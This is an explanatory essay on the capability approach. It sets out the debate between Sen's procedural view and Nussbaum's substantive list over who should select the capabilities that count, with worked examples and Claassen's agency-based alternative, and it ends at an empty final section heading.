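# Who should choose which capabilities count? Sen's procedural approach and its substantive rival

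## What does the capability approach measure, and what does it leave open?

The capability approach is a framework for judging people's lives, and their laws, institutions and policies, by what people are able to do and to be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in a lecture at Stanford University in 1979, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later developed it into a partial theory of justice. Researchers in economics, education, public health and development studies now use it to measure poverty, compare countries, plan curricula and argue about what governments owe their citizens. Its best-known application is the Human Development Index, a measure of health, schooling and income that the United Nations Development Programme launched in 1990 as an alternative to national income per head.

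### Functionings and capabilities

A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished, being literate, travelling or voting. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning if one chooses to. *The capability approach* (Robeyns and Byskov, 2025) describes functionings as capabilities that people have realized.

*Human Rights and Capabilities* (Sen, 2005) uses the standard illustration, comparing Mahatma Gandhi, who fasted in protest against British rule in India, with a starving famine victim. Neither man is well nourished, so anyone who looks only at functionings will put them in the same category. But Gandhi could have eaten and chose not to, while the famine victim had no such choice.

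A permission that somebody cannot use does not count as a capability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has a legal right to vote but no transport to the nearest polling station, 200 kilometres away. She is formally free to vote but lacks the capability. Robeyns (2017), in *Core Ideas and the Framework*, points out that capabilities also have to be open together. A poor single parent in a country without decent social provision may be able to work long hours or look after her children properly, but not both. A survey with separate questions about each opportunity would overstate how well off she is.

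Researchers usually find functionings easier to observe than capabilities. A census, for example, can record who went to school more easily than who could have gone. Researchers therefore often measure capabilities by counting achievements and treating them as evidence of opportunity. This is reasonable for life expectancy, since few people choose to die young, but less reliable for activities such as voting.

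### Why not income, utility or primary goods?

Sen objects to income as a measure because it is a means, and people differ in what they can get out of the same means. A bicycle gives someone mobility only if she can ride it, the road is passable, and her society lets her ride. Capability theorists call such circumstances conversion factors. Countries differ in a similar way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* compares South Africa and the Philippines using United Nations data from 2010. South Africa had a higher income per head ($9,812 against $4,002), but its life expectancy was much lower (52 years against 72.3) and its people had slightly less schooling on average (8.2 years against 8.7).

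Utility, meaning pleasure or the satisfaction of desire, seems more promising because it at least reflects what goods do for people. Utilitarians judge a distribution by the sum of everyone's utility. In his Stanford lecture *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) imagined two people dividing a fixed income. One is disabled and gets half as much utility from any given income as the other, whom Sen calls a "pleasure-wizard". The sum is largest when one more unit of income would add the same utility to either person, which requires giving the disabled person less income than the other.

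An example with invented numbers shows how maximising total utility can favour a pleasure-wizard over a disabled person. Suppose the pleasure-wizard's utility is the square root of his income, the disabled person's is half the square root of his, and they have 100 units of income to divide. An equal split gives them utilities of about 7.07 and 3.54, a total of 10.61. The total peaks at 11.18 when the pleasure-wizard gets 80 and the disabled person 20, so the person who started at a disadvantage also ends up with less money. Sen added that a disabled person might instead benefit more than anyone else from an extra unit of income, in which case utilitarians would favour him, but he objected that nothing guarantees this.

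If the aim were equal utility instead of the largest sum, the disabled person in this example would receive 80. Sen replied by supposing that the man is as content as his neighbours because he has a jolly disposition, low aspirations, or a faith that promises him a reward after death. Under equal utility, he then has no claim to extra help, although he can move about no better than before. Sen later described beggars, landless labourers and subjugated housewives who come to terms with their lot in the same way. Philosophers say such people have adaptive preferences, meaning preferences they have lowered or reshaped to fit deprived circumstances.

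The third alternative came from the American political philosopher John Rawls, who measured advantage by primary goods: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect, which any rational person is presumed to want. Rawls held that inequalities in these goods must work to everyone's advantage, with priority for the worst off. That rule gives no special claim to a disabled person with an ordinary bundle of primary goods. Rawls defended the omission by arguing that hard cases distract our moral perception by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen replied that hard cases exist and that the problem extends well beyond them, because needs vary with health, climate, working conditions and body size. He accused Rawls of a kind of "fetishism" for locating advantage in goods rather than in a relation between goods and persons.

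The argument against Rawls is less conclusive than it first looked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that later philosophers found the two views hard to compare, because primary goods are one part of an integrated theory of political justice and capabilities are a general measure of well-being. Sen has also conceded that capabilities describe people's opportunities but not the fairness of the process by which people come to have them. Given equal care, women tend to live longer than men, so someone who cared only about an equal capability to live long could argue for giving men more medical attention than women with the same illness, which Sen rejects as unfair.

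### Why every use needs a selection

A functioning, by definition, need not be worth having. Snapping one's fingers is a functioning, and most people have the capability for it. Robeyns quotes two development scholars, Frances Stewart and Séverine Deneulin, who give riding a one-wheeled bicycle as a trivial example and committing murder as a bad one. Nussbaum has pointed out that where the law never punishes rape, would-be rapists have the capability to rape, and no state has reason to protect it. Some functionings are harder to classify as good or bad. Looking after a relative may be a joy for ten hours a week and a burden at sixty, or a burden from the start if the carer had no real choice. A trivial capability can also become important, as the choice between two brands of washing liquid does if one turns out to damage health.

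Some authors build value into the definition. In his 2005 article, Sen describes capability as the opportunity to achieve "valuable combinations of human functionings". Robeyns objects that this merges two decisions, whether to look at functionings and capabilities at all and which of them matter, when each needs its own defence. The neutral definition is also more useful for research, since someone who studies domestic violence may want to know how many husbands are in a position to commit it. But either definition requires a selection, because anyone who includes "valuable" in the definition still has to establish which functionings are valuable.

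The capability approach leaves three kinds of choice open. Somebody must always select the capabilities that count, and a stated set of these for some purpose is a capability list. Somebody must also weight the capabilities if the purpose calls for an overall judgment, and set thresholds if the question is who has too little. The selected capabilities, with any weights and thresholds, are the evaluation criteria. A historian can describe how a country's health and schooling changed over a century without weighting them. The Human Development Index combines its three dimensions with equal weights. Nussbaum refuses to trade capabilities off against one another and asks the state to bring every citizen up to a minimum in each.

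### Two districts

A comparison of two imaginary districts shows how much depends on these choices. It uses the percentages of adults in each who have schooling, good health, safe movement outside the home and a say in the local council.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling | 90 | 70 |
| Health | 80 | 70 |
| Safe movement | 40 | 70 |
| A say in the council | 30 | 60 |
| Average of schooling and health | 85 | 70 |
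| Average of all four | 60 | 67.5 |

An official who looks only at schooling and health, perhaps because the ministry already collects those figures, will report that A leads by 85 to 70. A colleague who counts all four equally will report that B leads by 67.5 to 60. Neither has made a mistake about the arithmetic or the districts. Their rankings differ because they chose different criteria.

Changing the weights can reverse the ranking again. If all four capabilities count, with schooling weighted the same as health and safe movement the same as a say in the council, A ranks first only when schooling and health together carry more than two thirds of the total weight. So people need not agree on exact weights to agree on a ranking. If one resident gives schooling and health half the weight and another gives them 60 per cent, both will put B first. Sen relies on overlaps of this kind. In an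 example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, four people value a unit of literacy at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health, and all four must still prefer two units of health and one of literacy to the reverse. Residents will not share a ranking if their weights for schooling and health fall on both sides of two thirds, as they would if a third resident gave the pair 80 per cent.

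Thresholds matter just as much. If the standard is that at least half of all adults should have each capability, B passes on all four counts and A fails on two. If the standard is three quarters, A passes on two and B passes on none. The figures themselves also depend on a threshold. Somebody had to decide how many years in a classroom count as "having schooling" before calculating the 90 per cent, and readers of a published index seldom see that decision.

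### One framework, many theories

Several critics, including Nussbaum, have faulted Sen for never saying which capabilities matter. Robeyns (2017), in *Critiques and Debates*, thinks much of this dispute arose because people used the same name for the general capability approach and for particular capability theories or applications. In her view, the general approach is an open framework that needs no list of capabilities, because people can apply it to a poverty survey, a school curriculum or a constitution, and no single list could suit all of those. A particular theory or application has a definite purpose and does have to select capabilities.

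Sen's own practice fits the distinction. In his 1979 lecture, he picked out the ability to move about, to meet one's nutritional needs, to be clothed and sheltered, and to take part in the life of the community. When the economist Mahbub ul Haq asked for help with a global index ten years later, Sen accepted a far shorter list that available statistics could support. According to Robeyns, Sen objects to using one list for every purpose, and wants procedures taken seriously wherever a theory or application needs a selection.

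This seems right, and it clears Sen of the charge that he left a gap in the framework. But two people can agree that they are measuring poverty in districts A and B, and that this purpose requires a list, and still disagree about what belongs on the list and who is entitled to decide.

### The substantive and the procedural approach

There are two main answers in the literature on that last point. Those who take the substantive approach select capabilities by philosophical argument about what matters. The philosopher Claassen (2011), in *Making Capability Lists*, calls this the philosophical position and attributes it to Nussbaum, who defends a list of ten central capabilities as requirements of human dignity. Those who take the procedural approach select capabilities through public reasoning, an open discussion in which the people concerned give reasons for their judgments and examine those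 of others. Claassen calls this the democratic position and attributes it to Sen, who objects to theorists fixing a list before any such discussion.

The procedural and substantive approaches disagree about what justifies a list of capabilities, but they can agree on what the list contains. If a village assembly deliberated and adopted Nussbaum's ten capabilities, a proceduralist would say that the assembly's reasoning justified the list in that village, while Nussbaum would say that the list was already justified.

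Sen (1999), in *Development as Freedom*, equates capabilities with "substantive freedoms", a phrase that recurs throughout the literature. Here "substantive" means real rather than merely formal. The woman who lives 200 kilometres from the polling station, for example, lacks a substantive opportunity to vote. This sense of the word is unrelated to the substantive approach to selecting capabilities, which Sen opposes.

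In the case of the two districts, substantive theorists and proceduralists disagree about how to decide whether a say in the council belongs among the criteria. A substantive theorist would argue from what a decent human life requires, and would not need a vote to reach a conclusion. A proceduralist would want the residents of A and B to discuss it. At present, 70 per cent of adults in A have no say in the council, and some of them may have stopped wanting one.

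## How can a philosopher justify a list of capabilities?

In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) intends her list of ten central capabilities for questions of justice, such as whether districts A and B treat their residents justly. Political participation is on the list, so she would count a say in the council among the criteria, whatever the residents of A have come to want. In her view, people who only want to compare two regions do not need the list and can look at whatever capabilities interest them.

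### Ten capabilities and a threshold

| Capability | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Life | Living to a normal age |
| Bodily health | Good health, including reproductive health, with enough food and adequate shelter |
| Bodily integrity | Free movement, safety from assault (including at home), sexual satisfaction and reproductive choice |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Education, free expression, religious practice, pleasurable experiences |
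| Emotions | Love, grief, gratitude and justified anger, in a life that fear has not stunted |
| Practical reason | Forming a view of what is good and planning one's life accordingly |
| Affiliation | Living with other people and caring about them; respect as an equal, without discrimination |
| Other species | A relationship with animals, plants and nature |
| Play | Laughter, games and recreation |
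| Control over one's environment | Taking part in politics; owning property and seeking work on equal terms |

Practical reason and affiliation have a special place on Nussbaum's list because they are involved in all eight of the other capabilities. If officials feed people well but give them no part in planning their own food and health, she thinks the officials are treating adults like infants.

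The threshold that a just state must secure differs between capabilities. Justice may require only that everyone has adequate housing. But Nussbaum asks for equality in voting and religious freedom, because a state that gave women half as many votes as men would insult them, no matter how useful those votes were.

Since having one capability cannot make up for lacking another, a citizen whose government suppresses her religion has a complaint even if she is comfortable, well fed and safe. Sometimes a household cannot have everything on the list at once. For example, some poor parents in India keep their children out of school because the family needs the children's wages. An economist would ask how to trade off schooling against income. Nussbaum calls the choice tragic, meaning every option wrongs somebody, and asks how a government could spare people from having to make it. Her example is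 the Indian state of Kerala, where the government brought in flexible school hours and a midday meal worth more to families than the lost wages, and where illiteracy has almost disappeared.

### Why Nussbaum thinks Sen needs a list

Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, argued that Sen cannot use capabilities to say what justice requires until he names the ones that matter. Sen often writes as if freedom in general were the goal, but some freedoms limit others, and some are trivial or harmful. For example, if rich people may give as much as they like to political campaigns, a poor person's vote is worth less, so a government has to decide which freedom to protect.

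Sen answered Nussbaum at a public discussion in Bielefeld in July 2001. He said that freedom is always good in itself, although people can misuse it, just as men can use their strength to beat women. Nussbaum was not satisfied, arguing that an employer's freedom to discriminate by race is unjust by definition and so has no innocent use. In her view, whether a freedom is good depends largely on how one describes it, and a theory of justice has to choose the descriptions.

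How strongly people want a freedom is a poor guide to its importance. Motorcyclists might pay a good deal to ride without helmets, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. Nussbaum still holds that justice requires the right to vote but not the freedom to ride without a helmet.

She also denies that switching from goods to capabilities solves much by itself. Someone could turn Rawls's whole list of primary goods into a list of capabilities, and it would still leave out the daily care that many people depend on and that women mostly provide.

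Nussbaum argues that Sen already has a list implicitly, because he writes about health, schooling and political liberty as though every government should secure them. Crocker (2008), in *Evaluating Functionings and Capabilities*, recalls comparing Nussbaum's list in 1995 with the capabilities Sen had mentioned. He counted 12 items in common, 13 that only Nussbaum had and one that only Sen had. Crocker later decided that the exercise was misleading, since Sen was illustrating what people may have reason to value, while Nussbaum was prescribing to everyone. This difference weakens the charge that Sen is inconsistent, because a person can have firm opinions about what matters and still deny that those opinions should settle the criteria for other people.

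Even so, a theory of justice needs some list, and each nation could draw up its own. Nussbaum replies that a nation could then make it right to deny girls an education merely by believing it was right. Gandhi, Martin Luther King and the early feminists had good arguments long before most people agreed with them. If she is right, some standards of justice hold whether or not people have agreed to them, but she still has to show that her ten capabilities are among them.

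### From equal worth to the ten items

Nussbaum starts from the principle that each person is an end, so nobody's life counts merely as a means to the good of others. Capabilities therefore belong to individuals. Many governments have supported the family as a single unit, which can hide the fact that a wife has far fewer opportunities than her husband. Nussbaum also observes that many poor people in the Indian state of Gujarat take pride in its economic development although they gain little from it. Their pride does not change her assessment, because she asks what each of them is able to do. In district A, each of the 60 per cent of adults who cannot move about safely would have a claim, however well the district did on average.

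This principle determines whose lives an assessor should examine. To decide what to look for, Nussbaum asks which freedoms are so central that a life without them is not worthy of human dignity. She admits that dignity is a vague notion and that anyone who treated it as self-evident could use it capriciously. She gives it content through related ideas, such as respect, equality and agency, and through judgments about cases, such as the schooling of children with severe cognitive disabilities. Many of these children might be satisfied without schooling, so a theory that aimed at satisfaction could leave them uneducated. Nussbaum holds that a school fails to respect the dignity of a child with Down syndrome if it does not develop the child's mental powers.

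Nussbaum's selection of capabilities is a moral judgment from the start, because she does not derive the list from human nature alone. Human beings are born with the potential for cruelty as well as for thought, and some could learn to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on their heads. Adam Smith wrote that people deprived of education were "mutilated and deformed", but nobody would say that of a child whose capacity for cruelty had withered, or who had never learned to whistle upside down.

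Each item on the list needs its own justification. For play, Nussbaum begins with the "double day" of women who do a paid job and then all the housework and care at home. Exhaustion keeps them from friendships, politics and better work, and damages their health. She adds that play is itself part of a worthwhile life. She makes a similar case for a wife's right to refuse sex, which societies failed to recognise for centuries, by showing how safety inside the home affects women's health and their equality as citizens and workers. She leaves some questions open, such as whether people have a right to plural marriage or to school their children at home.

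Nussbaum developed the list over years of discussion with people from different cultures. Such discussion can expose a local prejudice or an omission. When people disagree about an item, she judges by the quality of the arguments rather than the number of supporters.

Nussbaum uses Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. A person compares general principles with judgments about particular cases and, where they clash, revises whichever seems less secure, until the whole set fits together. Someone who believes that satisfaction is all that matters, and also that disabled children should go to school, may on reflection give up the principle. Someone who believes that all people have equal worth, and also that what a husband does to his wife is a private matter, may give up the second belief. The resulting convictions support one another rather than all following from a single premise.

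The last step, also from Rawls, is the idea of an overlapping consensus. Nussbaum hopes that people who disagree about religion and the meaning of life will agree on political principles, each for their own reasons. A Roman Catholic could endorse the list without giving up her view of the Church's authority. The American Amish think it wrong to take part in politics, yet they support other citizens' right to vote. To make such agreement possible, Nussbaum does not ask anyone to accept that an autonomous life is better than an obedient one. She criticises John Stuart Mill for treating autonomy as good for everybody, because she thinks this shows too little respect for people who prefer to live under religious authority. She does insist that such people keep basic opportunities and a way to leave that life.

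### What the list leaves to citizens

Nussbaum words the items in general terms so that each nation can work out the details through its own constitution, courts and legislature. She gives examples in *Aspiration and the Capabilities List* (2015), a talk to a conference of capability researchers. Schools in every country should teach pupils to read, calculate and think critically, but the history and literature they teach will differ. Countries may also differ on whether to support Ayurvedic medicine alongside Western medicine.

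Nations also set their own thresholds, and Nussbaum wants them to aim high without asking for the impossible. India made schooling an enforceable constitutional right in 2010, before many of its states could deliver it. She approves, because Kerala and Tamil Nadu had already come close to delivering it, which showed other states that it could be done.

A second safeguard is that the state secures capabilities and leaves people to decide whether to use them. It guarantees the vote without making anyone go to the polls. Children are an exception because they must attend school to have choices as adults. Nussbaum makes another exception for respect. She imagines a government that gives every citizen a penny, which they can either hand back for respectful treatment or keep and be humiliated. She says no government should make respect optional in this way.

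Nussbaum also separates justifying the list from putting it into effect. She thinks good arguments support it everywhere, but she wants people to adopt it through their own politics. Outsiders may try to persuade them, but may use sanctions or military force only in response to the gravest crimes against humanity. By 2015 she had applied the same thought to foreign aid, arguing that rich countries have a duty to help poorer ones reach the threshold but should not bypass their democratic decisions.

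The list is also open to revision, and Nussbaum has revised it. Crocker notes that later versions are more general, so that a person who lacks one of the senses no longer falls short of a fully human life. Nussbaum also changed her mind about free speech. In 2003, she wrote that Germany's ban on antisemitic publications seemed justified by the country's history but might be too restrictive for the United States. After campaigns in India against books about Hinduism, including Wendy Doniger's *The Hindus*, she withdrew the German example in a 2015 talk, because she now expected people to abuse any exception based on a nation's history. She defended a high and nearly uniform standard of free speech for all countries.

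The episode shows that she is sincere about revision. It also shows a limit to the other safeguards. Nations may fill in the details, but in her theory the philosopher judges how much discretion they have, and in this case she reduced it.

### Does dignity yield the list?

Crocker accepts that human beings have equal dignity and that it rests on their ability to shape their own lives. He objects that this idea "does no work" in selecting the items on Nussbaum's list, since she does not show why a being with dignity should have opportunities to play, to use the senses or to control the political environment. He finds it hard to see how the dignity of someone with advanced dementia could depend on play or political control. He suspects that Nussbaum added dignity to a theory she already had. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, she presented her list as an Aristotelian account of a flourishing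 human life. She later offered it as a basis for constitutional guarantees that people with different ideas of a good life could accept. The list has survived this large change in the theory behind it, which lends his suspicion some support.

Part of the objection depends on reading Nussbaum as a follower of Immanuel Kant, who located dignity in the capacity for moral reasoning. Nussbaum had rejected that view in 2003. She wrote that human dignity is the dignity of a certain kind of animal, one that grows, falls ill and needs care, and she included babies and old people with dementia. On this account, people with dementia have claims to food, affection and enjoyment, and play fits easily among them. Political control is harder to justify. Nussbaum allows a guardian to vote for someone who cannot choose, which may protect that person's standing as a citizen but hardly gives her any control.

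Nussbaum never claims to deduce the items on her list from dignity alone. She treats dignity as one element in a network of ideas, and each item needs its own detailed argument, like the one she gives for play. This is a good answer to the charge that her deduction fails, but it makes the list less secure than a deduction would, because each item is only as strong as the argument for it. Her argument about the "double day" of paid work and housework shows convincingly that exhausted women lose other capabilities. Her further claim that play is part of any worthwhile life rests on a judgment that readers may not share.

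Someone could also accept Nussbaum's idea of dignity and conclude that it rules out a philosopher's list. Nussbaum wants to respect people's power to define their own lives, but the lives they can lead depend on which capabilities the state secures, so whoever selects the capabilities has already made part of that choice. A citizen with no interest in animals or recreation may have to pay taxes to support both, while her own projects get nothing. On this argument, if all people have equal worth, they should have an equal part in the selection, and dignity requires only a fair democratic process.

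Nussbaum can reply that nobody has to use the capabilities and that citizens decide whether to adopt the list. This answers the fear that a philosopher will rule over them, but not the complaint that she worked out without them what their dignity requires. A better reply is that equal dignity limits what even a fair process may decide. Nussbaum would prohibit slavery even if a majority wanted it and the slaves had signed contracts. Her critic can agree, since a slave cannot take part in the process as an equal. But this reason easily supports political rights, safety and schooling, and gives little support to play or a relationship with other species.

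### Is there a consensus?

Robeyns doubts that the overlapping consensus exists, because it would need a shared basis of tolerance, which is unlikely in a world with such deep cultural, religious and political divisions. Nussbaum imagines a woman who believes in the seclusion of women but still supports the listed freedoms for all women, although she will use few of them. There may be many such women, but a person who thinks that God requires every woman to be secluded has a reason to oppose women having these freedoms as well as using them.

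Crocker finds it unclear whether Nussbaum means that everyone accepts the list or only that it is compatible with every moral outlook. Nussbaum usually answers such doubts by saying that a claim can be right before it is popular, so the consensus may lie in the future. That is a fair defence of the list's truth. But if agreement is only a hope, it cannot show that her list is better than a rival one, because the rival's supporters can hope for agreement too.

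The justification therefore depends mostly on reflective equilibrium, which each philosopher reaches in her own mind. Nussbaum listens to many people, but she decides whose testimony to trust and whose to discount as an adaptive preference. Two careful philosophers who heard the same testimony could end up with different lists. Both would probably include health and education, but they might well differ over play.

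### Claassen's argument from agency

Claassen, who has also defended philosophers' right to propose lists, seeks a narrower criterion than dignity. *An Agency-based Capability Theory of Justice* (2017) presents his theory as an alternative to both Nussbaum's and Sen's, for readers who think that hers prescribes too much about the good life and that his relies too heavily on procedure. *Capabilities in a Just Society* (2018) builds a complete theory on this criterion.

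Claassen starts from the fact that people act within social practices, such as families, religions and workplaces. A woman who farms her father's land and keeps his household's customs is an agent because she takes part in such a practice. She also has what Claassen calls navigational agency if she can leave for another kind of life or has a fair chance to change how the household works. The basic capabilities are those people need for navigational agency. They fall into three groups: empowerment, which includes education and civil liberties; subsistence, which includes health, food and housing; and political participation.

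This gives a theorist a way to keep items off the list. Liberal Currents' *The Capabilities Approach and the Problem of Perfectionism* points out that once people start naming capabilities, it is hard to know where to stop, and gives the example of someone whose idea of a good life requires skis and lift passes. Claassen can reply that nobody needs to ski to move between social practices. All four capabilities in the comparison of districts A and B would probably pass his test. Play would be harder to justify, except as the rest people need to stay healthy. The test also sets the threshold for each capability at the level a given person needs to develop navigational agency, whereas Nussbaum largely leaves thresholds to nations.

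Claassen defends the importance of navigational agency with a transcendental argument, which tries to show that people cannot consistently deny a conclusion because something they already do commits them to it. People who take part in social practices claim rights within them. If they are rational, Claassen argues, they must on reflection come to see themselves as able to move between practices, and so must claim a right to do that too. The reviewer of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews expects this step to attract the most scepticism. A devout and thoughtful person might understand herself entirely through her faith and see no inconsistency in having no wish to leave it.

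The reviewer suggests that the ideal may be attractive even if the argument fails, because a decent theory should not leave people locked into the practices they were born into. That is plausible, but it is a moral judgment of the same kind as Nussbaum's judgments about dignity. For readers who accept that agency comes first, Claassen offers a clearer reason to include or exclude each capability than dignity does, but he gives other readers no compelling reason to accept that premise.

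They may also have more reason to object to Claassen than to Nussbaum. Claassen calls his theory moderately perfectionist. Perfectionism is the view that some ways of living are good for people whether or not they want them, and his version is moderate because the state promotes freedom and autonomy but not any more specific way of life. A member of an authoritarian religion could support Nussbaum's list without agreeing that autonomy is valuable in general, but could not accept Claassen's reasons for his own list.

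Another objection to the focus on agency, from the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews critic, is that people sometimes care about suffering whether or not it affects anyone's agency. Claassen himself says that his theory leaves open questions about people with very limited agency. Crocker's example against Nussbaum, the person with advanced dementia, is a harder case for Claassen, because no amount of help will enable her to move between social practices.

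## Why does Sen refuse to fix a list?

Nussbaum and Claassen disagree about the premise from which a philosopher should derive a capability list. Sen has listed capabilities throughout his career, but he objects to having a philosopher settle which ones count.

Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, warned against building a "mausoleum" for a fixed and final list. He repeated the warning a year later, explaining that he is sceptical of a "cemented" list, meaning one that is complete, so that nobody can add to it, and permanent, so that no later discussion can change it. He also objects to theorists choosing such a list without general public discussion. He does not object to lists as such, and with the economist Jean Drèze he used short lists of elementary capabilities to study hunger and later to assess India's economic and social record. He expects some basic capabilities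 to appear on every relevant list in every society, and he calls Nussbaum's list extremely useful for stating minimal rights against deprivation.

Sen's position hardened during the 1990s. Crocker quotes a 1993 essay in which Sen had "no great objection" to a single list of the functionings that make up a good human life, although he worried that Nussbaum's might be "tremendously over specified". He did not say which items he had in mind. Sen described his own silence about a list as a "pause". He thought people would agree more easily to look at capabilities instead of incomes than they would agree on particular capabilities, and he wanted to secure the easier agreement first. By 1999, in *Development as Freedom*, he was arguing that the people concerned should choose the capabilities themselves.

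Crocker compared the capabilities listed by Sen and Nussbaum and found only one that was Sen's alone. David Clark repeated the comparison, including Sen's 1992 book *Inequality Reexamined*, and found eight more that only Sen had and one more that only Nussbaum had. If one more book can change the count so much, Sen was probably not working from a settled list. This supports Crocker's later view that Sen was only giving examples.

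Nussbaum's list is not cemented in Sen's sense, since she has revised it and asks each nation to work out the details. Crocker thinks Sen's worry is correct despite her disclaimers, because Nussbaum prepares the list before public discussion begins. Sen and Nussbaum still disagree about who should choose, and several of Sen's arguments do less to settle that question than he suggests.

### Purposes and circumstances

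Sen objects to using one fixed list of capabilities for every purpose, because people assess lives for different purposes. Leaving a capability off such a list gives it a weight of zero in every assessment, which Sen thinks could be very dogmatic.

Sen is right that different purposes need different lists, but Nussbaum can agree, because she offers her list only for questions of justice. The argument also doesn't settle who should choose, because an expert could write one list for a poverty survey and another for a constitution without consulting anyone.

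Priorities also vary with a society's circumstances. Sen says it was reasonable for India, at independence in 1947, to concentrate on elementary schooling and basic health, and to worry less about whether everyone could communicate across the country. After the internet spread, access to it became an important capability for all Indians. A defender of Nussbaum could say that only the means have changed, since people now use the internet for things already on her list, such as education, free expression and politics. This reply works because she words the items so generally, but such wording gives little help to an official who must choose between paying for internet connections and paying for clinics.

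Weights depend on circumstances too. Sen thinks no strict order of capabilities can work in general, because food should come first where people are dying of hunger, but shelter may deserve more weight where most people eat well and lack protection from the weather. Under a strict order, the smallest gain in a higher capability counts for more than any gain in a lower one. Suppose a district ranks nourishment above shelter in this way, and 98 per cent of its people are well nourished while 40 per cent have sound housing. The district would have to prefer a policy that raised nourishment to 98.1 per cent over one that raised housing to 90 per cent.

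Nussbaum does not rank her ten capabilities, but a government that cannot afford to bring everyone up to the threshold in all of them has to choose which to put first. She calls that choice tragic. Crocker proposes that a democratic body deliberate about it. Even someone who accepts Nussbaum's list could want this, because the list sets no priorities.

Sen concludes that pure theory cannot fix a list for all societies because it takes no account of the conditions in any one of them. This is a good argument against a philosopher who relies on theory alone. It is weaker against Nussbaum, who has studied Kerala and Gujarat, and weaker still against a civil servant who knows the country well. To show that the residents of districts A and B should choose their own criteria, Sen needs to identify something their discussion can do that a well-informed expert cannot.

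### How discussion changes what people value

Sen refuses to fix a list partly because societies learn. He credits feminist economists with showing the importance of freedoms that few people had clearly recognised, such as freedom from fixed family roles and from being belittled by the way others habitually talk. A list that nobody could amend would have left these out. But this only shows that people should be able to revise a list, as Nussbaum revises hers. Sen's example is also about scholars, so it does little to show that the general public should choose.

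Sen also makes the more ambitious claim that public discussion helps people form their values as well as report them. He calls this the constructive role of democracy. The two more familiar merits he recognizes are that taking part in politics is good in itself and that it makes governments respond to people's demands. In a 2002 book, he and Drèze argued that discussion can change even economic needs, which many people treat as plain facts. Wells (2013), in *Reasoning about Development*, cites Sen's example of family size. In some poor countries, people began to discuss openly how frequent childbearing affects mothers' well-being and freedom, and more of them came to see a smaller family as a basic need of women.

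If Sen is right about this, an opinion poll cannot replace discussion. A researcher who asked those women about their needs beforehand would have recorded views that many of them later changed. A philosopher might have reached the new view sooner, but her conclusion would not have changed how families and neighbours thought. This matters in practice, Wells argues, because laws are hard to enforce when many citizens reject the values behind them. South Africa's constitution, for example, bans discrimination based on sexuality, yet people there still suffer violence because of theirs.

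Wells's main example is India's National Rural Employment Guarantee Act of 2005. The Act gave every rural household a legal right to 100 days of paid manual work a year, with at least a third of the jobs for women. If the state could not find work for an applicant within 15 days, it had to pay compensation. Campaigners against hunger, women's groups, labour movements and left-wing parties all supported the law for their own reasons. When they thought civil servants had weakened the early drafts, they organised marches, sit-ins and public hearings, and parliament unanimously passed a revised version. Wells describes the result as a new capability for employment. This capability is not on Nussbaum's list, which includes only the right to seek work on equal terms.

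The campaign shows that people can agree on a new entitlement without sharing a theory of justice. It is weaker evidence that the people affected chose it. As Wells acknowledges, middle-class city dwellers and urban trade unionists did almost all the organising, on behalf of rural labourers who had very little political voice. Nussbaum's list would also have allowed the law, because a state may always secure more than the minimum on the list.

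Sen's complaint that a fixed list narrows democracy is fair when the list has constitutional force, but less so when it is a proposal that citizens can argue about and reject. A list narrows democracy when it has authority, for example because judges enforce it against a parliament or because officials stop collecting figures about anything else. Nussbaum wants nations to write her list into their constitutions, although she also wants them to decide this for themselves. Crocker objects that if her list were in a constitution, citizens would have few decisions left to make, and he would rather treat a list as a menu for discussion.

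### Reasoning with outsiders

Sen thinks a claim about rights or capabilities has force only if it can survive open discussion among people with wide access to information. He therefore does not accept whatever a community believes, despite Nussbaum's worry about nations that deny girls an education. A government that jails its critics cannot disprove a human right by pointing out that few people in the country take it seriously.

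Sen also refuses to confine the discussion to one society. Rawls asked which principles people would choose from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position in their society. Sen calls this closed impartiality because only members of the society take part. Dumitru (2018), in *Feminism, Agency and Objectivity*, explains two of Sen's objections. A closed group may ignore outsiders affected by its decisions, which Sen calls exclusionary neglect. Its members may also share a local prejudice that the veil does not remove, which Sen calls procedural parochialism.

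Sen prefers open impartiality, which brings in the views of people elsewhere. He takes the idea from Adam Smith, who thought we can judge our own sentiments only by viewing them from a certain distance, as other people would.

Sen's account of positional views explains why this distance helps. A short-sighted professor may believe that nobody in the back row is cheating. Sen calls this belief positionally objective, although it may be false, because anyone with the same eyesight in the same place would share it. He says something similar about women in rural India who had little sense that their health was worse than other people's. Anyone with the same schooling and information might have agreed with them, but a comparison with what people know elsewhere would show how deprived they were.

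Sen thinks everyone sees the world from some position. He wants people to compare what they see from different positions and form a judgment that takes account of all of them, which he calls trans-positional. Suppose most of the people without a say in district A's council are women. A resident who has never heard a woman speak there may believe that women have nothing useful to add. A woman on district B's council could tell her what changed when women joined it, and might learn from her why women in A find it hard to attend.

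Sen wants this scrutiny to apply to every society. He would have distant observers examine the death penalty in the United States as well as the stoning of women for adultery under the Taliban. He also points out that criticism people call foreign often has supporters at home. He says that calling imprisoned Iranian dissidents ambassadors of Western values only adds insult to injury.

This brings Sen closer to Nussbaum than their dispute over lists suggests, because both think a majority can be wrong. But it leaves unclear whether a claim has to survive a discussion people actually hold or only one they would hold under better conditions. A community that argues badly may end up with bad criteria if actual discussion decides. If the test is a discussion under better conditions, a philosopher can try to work out alone what people would conclude, which is close to what Nussbaum does.

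Sen seems to need both the idea of discussion under better conditions, to criticise repressive governments, and actual discussion, because only that can change people's values. He can combine them by treating the result of any actual discussion as provisional and letting people it left out reopen it. This suits his dislike of final lists, but it means a community's decision never fully settles which criteria are right.

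### Is Sen a capability theorist?

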